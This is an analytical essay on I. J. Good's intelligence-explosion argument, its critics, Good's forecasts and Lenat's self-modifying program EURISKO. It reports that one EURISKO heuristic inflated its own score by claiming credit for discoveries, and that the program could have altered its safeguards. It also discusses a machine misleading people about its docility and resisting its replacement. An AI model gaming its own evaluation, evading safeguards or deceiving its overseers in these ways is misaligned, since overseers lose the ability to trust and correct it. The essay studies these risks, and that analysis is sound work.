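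Good started with a lizard because a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and our ancestors were human for only about the last million. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in the early stages. This is suggestive, but the last million years began with something like an ape, not a lizard. The ancestors of lizards and people separated roughly 300 million years ago, so that is the relevant period for getting from a lizard to a baby. It is still only about a tenth of the history of life, but evolutionary time is a poor measure of how hard something is to engineer.

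Good thought he had more direct evidence that methods of reinforcement worked, and in a footnote he cited Friedberg's and Samuel's programs as examples that already used them. Samuel's program was a fair example, but Friedberg's was a strange choice, especially because Minsky had called it a failure compared with pure chance in a 1961 survey that Good recommended as "excellent" in another note. Good defended reinforcement by arguing that it might work much better in a machine built somewhat like a brain, with partly random networks and many parts operating at once, though no experiment of the time had shown this.

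The step from the baby to the baby Newton assumes that a larger brain is a better one. Good considered the possibility that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as firms and countries can be too large, and he noted that this would explain why genius is allied to madness. He preferred other explanations, including that geniuses and madmen have often suffered ill-treatment in childhood, and that human heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine.

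Good also asked whether a machine would want to design a much better one, since a selfish machine might refuse to create its own replacement. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He seems to have regarded self-modification and successor design as two ways to get the same result, with the choice depending partly on the machine's motives.

Good admitted that all this might be wrong. Machines might hit a "ceiling" and remain fantastically useful but uninspired, in which case he expected the explosion in science to come from specially bred men and women. Perhaps only they would find out how to raise the ceiling for machines. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and he guessed that it would all happen by 1978. One of the book's editors added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial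 intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them. This is a difficulty for Good's argument, since designing a better machine might be one of those problems.

In the same chapter, Good added a note to his words about an explosive development. It defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, and cites the IBM lecture and page 107 of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951. If the same point appears on that page, Good had thought of the explosion within about a year of Turing's paper, and at least five years before Ashby published his amplifier.

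### Who decides what is better?

Between Samuel's program and Good's chapter, the thing that improves changed from a list of weights to a whole machine. The table shows two other things that changed with it.

| Proposal or program | What improves | Who or what judges the improvement | Do gains help to produce further gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Weights | Samuel's fixed rules | Somewhat, within checkers |
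| Friedberg's Herman | A program | The Teacher | No |
| Von Neumann's automaton | A machine's description, by accident | Whether the offspring can reproduce | Possibly, above the threshold |
| Ashby's amplifier | The solution to a problem | Conditions set by the designer | No |
| Good's learning of type II | The way of learning | Partly the machine | Yes, in principle |
| Good's educated machine | The next machine | Good did not say | Yes |

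Samuel's program somewhat improved its own ability to improve, because better weights gave better backed-up scores, which in turn gave better corrections to the weights. But the program never improved the procedure for making those corrections.

In his 1958 lecture, Good described learning of type II, in which a learner improves the method it uses to modify its procedure. He called that method "a procedure of type II". In the noughts-and-crosses program, it is the rule that adds 1 to certain numbers after a win and subtracts 1 after a loss. Through learning of type II, the program might discover, for example, that it learns faster if it subtracts 2 after a loss. A third type could improve the method of improving the rule, and so on. Good conjectured that successive layers of the brain's cortex correspond to higher and higher types.

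Samuel's experiments contain a clear case of type II learning, but Samuel did this learning himself rather than leaving it to the program. After the first series of games, for example, he made the program replace its terms less often. A machine that made such changes for itself would need a lot of practice, because testing each learning rule requires a whole course of learning. The program's weights took 31 or 32 games to begin to settle. At that rate, testing ten rules once each would take over 300 games, and chance would still decide many of the comparisons.

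The machine would also need to recognise an improvement when it found one. Good thought that an automaton able to detect a better way of classifying its experiences could "reward" itself, and so improve without producing any response for a teacher to mark. He compared this to the pleasure a child takes in understanding things, which he remembered feeling when he was three.

In simple cases, a program can judge for itself how well it has grouped things. Suppose it has to divide the numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 into two groups. It can score each division by adding up the squared distances of the numbers from their group's average, with a lower total being better. Dividing them between 3 and 11 gives a total of 4, while dividing them between 2 and 3 gives about 63, so the program can tell that the first division is better. In a note to the 1962 chapter, Good suggested a more general test,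 which checks whether the members of a class also resemble each other in properties that the machine did not use to form the class. If a machine sorts animals by shape and then finds that those in one group also share a body temperature, it has probably found a real kind, and should reinforce whatever led it to that grouping.

Good knew of no such test for most kinds of knowledge. He thought a test would require a measure of how simple a hypothesis is, and that without this measure people rely on "a feeling of aesthetic pleasure" in a simple and cogent idea. An automaton would need something equivalent, even if it was far from the best possible measure.

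Good did not connect any of this with the intelligence explosion, although both ideas are in the same lecture. A machine that designs better machines must also be able to tell a good design from a bad one. Scoring its own designs for simplicity would hardly be enough, since a simple design can fail to work. A new version of a checkers program can be tested by playing it against the old one, but Good did not propose a similar test for general intelligence.

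### Minsky's threshold

By the mid-1960s, the idea had spread beyond Good. In a September 1966 *Scientific American* article on artificial intelligence, Marvin Minsky wrote that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He predicted that as the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, people would begin to see what they call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. The machine in his Dartmouth plans eleven years earlier had a model only of its surroundings.

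Unlike Good, Minsky was writing about programs, so he did not need a new machine for every improvement. He agreed with Good that each improvement would help produce the next, and that the result would change the world. He gave no date and found it hard to say how close the threshold was. Von Neumann had guessed how many parts a machine needs to build its equal, but nobody had a comparable figure for how much a program must know before it can usefully improve itself.

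## Does Good's argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

The best-known statement of the intelligence explosion takes up three sentences of a long article, most of which is about how a brain might store meanings. Good finished the first draft in April 1963, amended it slightly in May 1964 and published it the following year. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in these steps:

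1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

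These steps cover only what would follow if someone built such a machine. Step 3 is close to true by definition, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity must beat them at design. Step 5 would hold even if the machine never improved, since a machine that invents better than any person would already relieve people of inventing. Step 4 is the substantive claim, and "unquestionably" is a strong word for it. In 1962 Good had thought it only "odds on" that machines would meet no ceiling.

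Good did answer one objection to step 3, that a machine able to design its own replacement might be unwilling to do so. As in 1962, he suggested that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead, this time by acquiring new equipment. This works for a machine that only wants to keep its job, but one that wanted to stay as it was would object to improving itself too.

### At double the cost

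In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. He thought Bowden's remark showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

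Good gave no calculation for the doubling. Twice the budget would buy twice as many artificial neurons, which he priced at ten dollars each. But in the same article he noted an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If the extra money goes on a second machine, the result is two ordinary minds. People also differ much less in brain size than in achievement, so the difference between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one probably lies mostly in how the brain is organised, which buying more neurons doesn't improve.

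Bowden's point has a different weakness, which is that a newborn's brain needs twenty years of education and the educated brain can't be copied. A machine of ordinary ability could be worth building because, once it had learned a profession, it could be copied without training each copy.

### One engineer or a thousand

An explosion requires each machine to design one better than itself. Steps 1 and 2 show only that the machine designs better than any person. If one person had designed it, it should be able to design a better machine than itself, since it would be a better designer than that person.

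A great many people would probably design the first ultraintelligent machine, building on one another's results over many years. It could far surpass each of them and still do less than all of them together. Suppose 1,000 engineers design it, and it does as much design work as 50 of them. If it joins the team, they will finish its successor about 5 per cent sooner than they would without it. If it works alone, and the successor takes as much work as it did, the job will take twenty times as long as the original project.

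The simplest repair is to run many copies. A hundred copies would do the work of 5,000 engineers if their work adds up as separate people's does. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a colleague wrote in defence of the idea, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A reader of their announcement objected that the copies are identical, while each human researcher brings different ideas and training. Davidson's colleague replied by imagining that a laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to settle for less talented ones.

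The reader conceded that a couple of extra Avas would help roughly in proportion, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench her blind spots. This matters for Good's argument because outdoing a community of thousands takes many copies, and the reader expects the gains to shrink at that scale.

### How large the returns have to be

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in 2010 as a mathematical induction. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he reasoned that if an AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, which can then do the same, the process reaches superintelligence after enough generations. The induction depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

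In this example, human designers have an ability of 100 and can build a machine with an ability of 110. If the thesis holds, the machine designs 10 per cent better than they do, so the machine it builds will be 10 per cent better than the one they built, at 121. The next will be at 133, and so on. If the thesis fails, and an improvement in the designer brings only half as large an improvement in the design, the gains halve with each generation. The table compares these two cases with one in between, where the first gain is 50 per cent and each later gain is 50 per cent divided by the generation number. Every series starts at 1.

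| Generation | 10 per cent every time | 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 per cent and so on | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 per cent and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 3.70 | 2.38 |
| 24 | 9.85 | 5.61 | 2.38 |
| 78 | About 1,700 | 10.0 | 2.38 |

Steady gains of 10 per cent reach about tenfold in 24 generations. Gains that halve each generation never bring the total above about 2.4 times the starting level. The series in between never stops growing but takes 78 generations to reach tenfold, which would count as an explosion only if the generations were very short.

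In all three series, machines design better machines, so step 3 is true in each, but step 4 holds in only one. The series would also be hard to tell apart early on. After three generations, the one that will grow fastest is behind the other two, which differ by less than 4 per cent.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made these returns the central question. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. The reaction keeps growing only if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, as in Turing's comparison of ideas with neutrons. In the table, gains of 10 per cent every time mean a k of 1.1, since each unit of improvement leads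 to 1.1 units in the next generation. In the halving series, k starts at 0.75 and falls towards 0.5.

In Fermi's reactor, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. Growth was slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, and the reactor could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to cause 1.0006 fissions by themselves, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the pace depends on the time between generations as well as the return from each one, and Good mentions neither in his argument.

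Yudkowsky described three possible worlds:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain in performance needs exponentially more computing, so a million units of work might return 6 (the logarithm of a million), and reinvesting the 6 would raise the return to only 6.000003. A million machines as clever as John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people. In this world Bowden was right.
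- In the "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. No single AI matters much, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year.
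- In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1. A machine rewrites its software, gets hold of far more computers and is soon clever enough to invent new technology for making faster ones.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the third world comes partly from evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more selection. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is right, natural selection did not become more intelligent as the animals did, so the fossils are evidence at most that better brains did not become much harder to find. They are not evidence of whether a better brain finds the next improvement more easily, which Yudkowsky presented as an open problem.

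### Is intelligence the same as skill at design?

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. He thought Turing was only a little better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes Chalmers's use of Turing on two grounds. First, Turing's work is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad adds that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

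The computer scientist Toby Walsh had a similar worry. *The Singularity May Be Near* quotes his objection that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task.

This objection is less of a problem for Good than for Chalmers, because Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes the ability to design machines. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics and chess but mediocre at designing machines would not qualify. But this definition sets a very high standard. Designing a better machine could involve electronics, manufacturing, programming, the study of learning and the management of a large project, and the machine would have to far surpass the best person at each. The objection then becomes a doubt about whether anyone will build a machine that satisfies step 1, and Good's claim that it would cost only double does little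 to remove that doubt.

### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow, and he thinks claims this strong need correspondingly strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones go first and each catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Engineers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as at the start.

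This evidence shows that returns diminish, but it does not show that they diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more effort than the one before. The number of human researchers did not double each time chip capacity did. If the researchers were machines running on the chips, and doubling chip capacity doubled the research, effort would grow by 100 per cent with each doubling while difficulty grew by 14 per cent. Each doubling would then take only 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first took two years, an infinite series of doublings would take less than five years in total.

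That would not happen, because chips cannot shrink forever. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. In this example, physics sets the limit, and the growing difficulty of research only delays reaching it. The example also requires only a moderate gain from adding copies. Research output grows faster than difficulty as long as doubling the number of machine researchers raises their total output by more than 14 per cent.

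Improving software might be harder than improving chips. A draft of *Rebooting the singularity* cited an estimate of r, the number of times performance doubles when total research effort doubles, for programs that solve a standard kind of optimisation problem called linear programming. If machine researchers multiply in proportion to performance, growth accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. After a correction that a reader suggested, the draft's 90 per cent confidence range for r was 0.82 to 2.42, which allows for either acceleration or slowing. Programs for linear programming may also be a poor guide to programs that think.

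Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

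Whether progress is linear depends on the measure, though. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds by ten, counting a draw as half a win. A program that gains 400 points a year makes linear progress by rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every year. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same point against the optimists, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, neither side can settle much by calling progress linear or exponential. It is more useful to ask how long each machine takes to design the next one.

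Thorstad is more convincing when he warns against assuming that past growth will continue. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that, in a famous 1960 model, it reached infinity by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off at around eleven billion by 2100.

However, Thorstad attacks a stronger claim than Good's, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom got this result by assuming that improvement becomes easier as the machine becomes more intelligent. He cited Moore's law as a case of steady progress from roughly constant effort, but the eighteenfold rise in effort contradicts that. Good predicted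 only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which could happen after a few successful generations even if the gains then shrank.

Some replies to Thorstad and other sceptics take this line. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one, but nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that rapid self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do in a short time. Good's reasoning seems to support no more than this. He should have written that an intelligence explosion would "possibly" follow if the returns hold up, rather than "unquestionably".

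### Waiting for the factory

Even a brilliant designer has to wait for someone to build and test the design. Thorstad calls such delays bottlenecks. In his example of an algorithm, if nine-tenths of the steps can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole calculation can become at most ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and power, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

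Suppose the first new machine takes nine months to design and three to build and test, and each generation is 10 per cent better than the last. If better machines speed up only the design work, in proportion to their ability, a tenfold gain takes 24 generations and 13.4 years. It would take 24 years if no step became faster, and 9.9 years if building and testing sped up at the same rate as design. The last of these generations takes about four months, and no later one can take less than three, because building and testing still take that long. The next tenfold gain takes almost seven years.

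So the factory keeps generations from shortening without limit, but growth continues at a very high rate. Thorstad writes at one point that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in his summary that it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The example supports only the first claim. Growth would stop only if a bottleneck reduced the gains themselves, such as a shortage of something the machines could not do without.

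Yudkowsky also answers that an intelligent agent will look for a way around an obstacle. A machine that lacked a chip factory might improve its software or use other people's computers, whereas a pile of uranium does not push out the rod that absorbs its neutrons. This makes an explosion in software more plausible than one in hardware. Good did not separate the two, and his self-improving machine was to acquire "new equipment", which somebody would have to make.

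### A million keynes

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he tried to estimate its value. An author named Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good made this sum a unit of money, the keynes. One keynes was more than three years of Britain's national output at the time. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more than Keynes. Because it would also give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", Good thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a million keynes.

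Good estimated that simulating all of a person's neurons might cost 100 billion dollars, but he doubted that anyone would spend more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or 100 million pounds. That was roughly 280 million dollars, so the simulation would cost over 350 times as much as he expected to be available. Spending a thousandth of a keynes for a chance at a million keynes breaks even if the chance of success is one in a billion.

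A calculation like this would justify almost any scheme. One with a one-in-a-million chance of success would be worth a keynes, and nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion for a machine that no one knows how to design. The calculation also counts only the favourable outcome, although Good wrote that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant. Suppose the machine is worth a million keynes if it turns out well and does equal harm if it turns out badly. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour, the expected value falls to 20,000 keynes and the break-even chance rises to one in 20 million. At even odds the expected value is zero, and no expenditure is justified.

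The value of the machine therefore depends on Good's proviso about docility, which people often leave out when they quote him. Both Yudkowsky and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* end the quotation at "need ever make" and put a full stop where Good had a comma.

Good's proviso that the machine be docile is also harder to satisfy than it seems. He expected the machine to tell people how to control it, but they need to know that it is docile before they can trust its advice. A machine that was not docile could give bad advice, and by definition it would be far better at misleading people than they would be at noticing. A docile machine could help with a smaller problem, such as how to control its successors, if people could independently check that it was docile.

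The successors matter because Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of being as docile as the one before, and one failure was enough to lose control, the chance of keeping control through 24 generations would be about 79 per cent. Good expected people to fear and respect the machines and perhaps even love them, and he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle one that had become obsolete. He said these remarks might appear fanciful to some readers but seemed "very real and urgent" to him.

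## How did Good's forecast for the twentieth century turn out?

Good gave dates for his machine as well as an argument for it. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, found four such dates.

| Where | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| IBM lecture of December 1958, printed in 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so between about 1972 and 1989 |
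| Chapter of 1962 | A machine that designs a better one, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
| Article of 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| Paper of 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

No such machine had appeared by the end of 2004, the last date that any of these forecasts allows.

Good's cost estimate changed even more than his date. In the lecture, he suggested 100 million dollars. Muehlhauser transcribes the 1962 figure as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about 500 million, with a range of 50 million to 5 billion. Good thought this would be "cheap at the price" and might even be too high, because electronic parts would work about a million times as fast as neurons. In 1965 he put the cost of simulating a whole brain at 100 billion dollars, 200 times his middle estimate of 1962.

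Good had probably given up on 1978 as the date for the machine by the time he wrote the 1965 article. In it, he expected that people working closely with computers would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further development. The machine could hardly be built before those grants arrived.

### What a missed date shows

A forecast made at slightly better than even odds should fail almost half the time. If "more probable than not" meant 55 per cent, Good was also giving a 45 per cent chance of reaching 2001 without the machine. Suppose a sceptic had put that chance at 90 per cent. No such machine was built, and that outcome was twice as likely on the sceptic's view as on Good's. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by two to one.

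Good would have measured the weight of this evidence in decibans, a unit that Turing devised for their wartime work. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, one deciban is the smallest weight of evidence that a person can notice intuitively, and Good developed the idea in his first book. Odds of two to one are about 3 decibans, so the failure is noticeable but far from decisive.

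The 1978 guess is more damaging because it was more precise. Good attached no probability to it and offered it only "for what it is worth". It almost certainly repeats the forecast from his lecture, since twenty years from December 1958 is December 1978. In the lecture he gave a range, and his estimate of 20 years applied only if somebody built the machine within the next 100 years, which he thought "odds on".

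If the range of 13 to 30 years had a two-in-three chance of being right, a machine that arrived within the hundred years had only about a 3 per cent chance of taking longer than 42 years, the time from the lecture to the end of 2000. If "odds on" meant 60 per cent, Good's assumptions therefore gave a 42 per cent chance that the century would end without the machine. Nearly all of that was the 40 per cent chance that it would not arrive by 2058 either. Anyone who still accepted these assumptions in 2001 should have lowered the chance of a machine by 2058 from 60 per cent to about 5 per cent.

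I think it is much more likely that the range was too narrow. Good was also overconfident about hardware, a subject he knew well. He wrote in 1965 that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, one of the fastest computers of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors reached a billion only around 2000.

Good was somewhat more optimistic than most of his colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. The date Good gave in 1970 was 22 years after the survey, but he was predicting a machine much more intelligent than an adult human.

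### The machine he described

Good's description of the machine has lasted much better than his dates. The table compares his 1965 article with present language models.

| What Good expected | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| A very large artificial neural net | Right |
| Massively parallel working | Right |
| Great facility with ordinary language | Right |
| An ordinary computer and a large, slower store of information under its control | Right, since language models can run programs and search the web |
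| Education partly by reward and punishment | Partly right |
| A body like a robot's, to make teaching easier | Wrong so far, as these models learnt mostly from text |
| Artificial neurons linked by tiny radios | Wrong |
| Ten dollars a neuron | Wrong |

Good deserves a lot of credit for choosing a neural net, because Minsky, in a 1961 survey that Good admired, doubted that this kind of gradual learning should play a central part. But Good was not certain. His article assumes a neural net partly to be definite, and Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a later recollection in which Good says he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine.

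Good argued that computers would probably be about a million times faster than the brain, but that the human cortex has about five billion neurons that can all work at the same time. He guessed that only a machine with millions of units operating in parallel could match the brain's powers of recall. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the imitation-game experiments, on about 16,000 processors, each with more than 16,000 small arithmetic units, for a total of about 270 million.

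But unlike a neuron, each of these units does the arithmetic for a great many connections in turn, which it can do because it is much faster. Good had allowed for this when he wrote that a machine made of fast, reliable parts might just possibly manage without massive parallelism. Present systems use both speed and parallelism.

Good suggested using radio to connect a huge number of neurons without a tangle of wires. Each neuron would have a miniature transmitter and a receiver with many filters. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger, and reinforcement would improve the tuning. Present systems don't need radios because a connection is a number in memory, and the machine strengthens it by changing that number.

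For the same reason, putting a price on each neuron makes little sense. The main cost is the processors. If Meta's 16,000 processors cost 30,000 dollars each, the total was 480 million dollars, which happens to be close to the middle estimate Good made in 1962. But a dollar bought about ten times as much in 1962, and LLaMA is not ultraintelligent.

Good was especially perceptive about language. He thought the machine would need it so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. In 1962 he had predicted that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation became possible, because both require a grasp of meaning. Language models learned to do both at about the same time. He also suspected that the designers would not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would largely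 take care of meaning itself. He was right, and the people who built language models did not use the theory of meaning that takes up most of his article.

Reinforcement is only part of how these models learn, since most of their training consists of predicting the next word. Good's rule for adjusting the connections was also different. Each connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. It would have a small chance of moving up one step whenever it helped to make a neuron fire or to stop one from firing, and a small chance of moving down one step after a long period without use. He wanted the changes to depend on chance because the strengths would otherwise vary too quickly for the machine to be useful.

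Present training methods solve the same problem by making every change tiny. If a connection has one chance in 1,000 of moving up a step each time it helps, it will rise by about 10 steps after helping 10,000 times. If it instead rises by a thousandth of a step every time, it will rise by 10 steps without relying on chance. The bigger difference is that present methods calculate which way to move each connection to improve the machine's answers. Good's rule, as he stated it, depends only on whether the connection contributed to a neuron's firing or silence, not on whether the answer was right.

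GPT-4.5, LLaMa and Claude all fit most of Good's description. AlphaZero has a neural net, parallel processing and reinforcement, but no language. Good therefore had the right general design more than fifty years early, but this didn't help him predict the date, probably because he couldn't have known how much computing and text the design would need.

### A program that wrote its own rules of thumb

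Good expected that until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats might come from people and machines working very closely together. This describes EURISKO well. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began EURISKO in 1976, and it was the best-known twentieth-century attempt to build a program that improved its own methods.

Eurisko grew out of Douglas Lenat's earlier program AM, which explored mathematics. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". It made small changes to the code that defined its concepts and kept the interesting results. It found numbers, addition, multiplication and primes this way, but after about 200 discoveries it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko,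 the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10.

Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, and they gave poor guidance about numbers. In the abstract of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limits to its apparent inability to discover powerful new heuristics for each field it opened up. Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as another kind of concept, so that the new program could examine its own heuristics, change them, and score them by how useful they had been.

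Lenat, in *EURISKO*, gives an example of how this worked:

1. One heuristic, H12, had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record.
2. H12 applied only when several conditions were all true. The program made a looser version that applied when any one of them was true.
3. The looser version claimed to be relevant much more often, but was not actually relevant any more often, so the program deleted it.
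4. The program then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them advised never replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.
5. Most of these were probably too extreme, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and kept a record of the results. Two survived, one of them in an altered form.

This is learning of type II, in Good's terms, because the program was improving the method by which it improved.

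EURISKO's greatest success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 features with around ten options each, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody could search all the designs. EURISKO repeatedly designed fleets, made them fight, and wrote new design rules based on the differences between winners and losers. This took 1,300 hours of computing.

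Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left it with 81 ships against 15. After three more exchanges it had 46 against 1. EURISKO won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

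EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to a real navy.

He also gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he had looked through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

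The results in other fields were more mixed.

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | About 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours, of which 200 were interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory |
| Programming in Lisp, its own language | Exposed a fault that slowed down a basic function. Most changes to its own code were useless or harmful, and a few were improvements |
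| Three-dimensional microcircuits | Several useful devices, including one that computes two logical functions at once. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting |
| Go | Applied general strategies from other games, but never played very well |

The circuits were probably the most useful of these. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe three experiments that produced some novel designs and design rules.

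### Why EURISKO levelled off

EURISKO could change almost everything about itself, and this caused trouble. One of its first new heuristics soon had a score of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could also have altered any safeguard he wrote, so he made a small part of the code impossible for it to change. EURISKO could modify its main control procedure too, but Lenat reported that its attempts to do so always led to bugs.

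The deeper difficulty was that a random change to a program seldom makes sense. Lenat came to think that AM had worked because Lisp suits mathematics. A useful mathematical idea often takes only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to it has a fair chance of producing another useful idea. Heuristics were much longer, and changing them in the same way almost always gave useless results.

Suppose a change to one line of a heuristic makes sense only if the program also changes one particular other line. If the program picks the second line at random, it will pick the right one half the time in a heuristic of 3 lines, but only one time in 59 in a heuristic of 60.

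Over six years Lenat broke the heuristics up into small labelled pieces, and their average length fell from 60 lines to 3. The program then began to produce good heuristics again. But Lenat did much of this work himself, and each new field needed new labels. EURISKO learnt to define some of them itself, about one for every seven heuristics.

I think EURISKO did not set off an intelligence explosion mainly because people had to find a good way of describing each field before the program could make much progress, and its improvements did little to reduce that work. An explosion would require new heuristics to help the program find the next ones faster, and Lenat gave no figures showing that they did. The program also did best where people had explored least. Lenat admitted that elementary mathematics might be too thoroughly explored for this kind of program to find anything new.

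Other researchers could not easily check any of this. According to LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI, nobody released the code until Lenat's death in 2023.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

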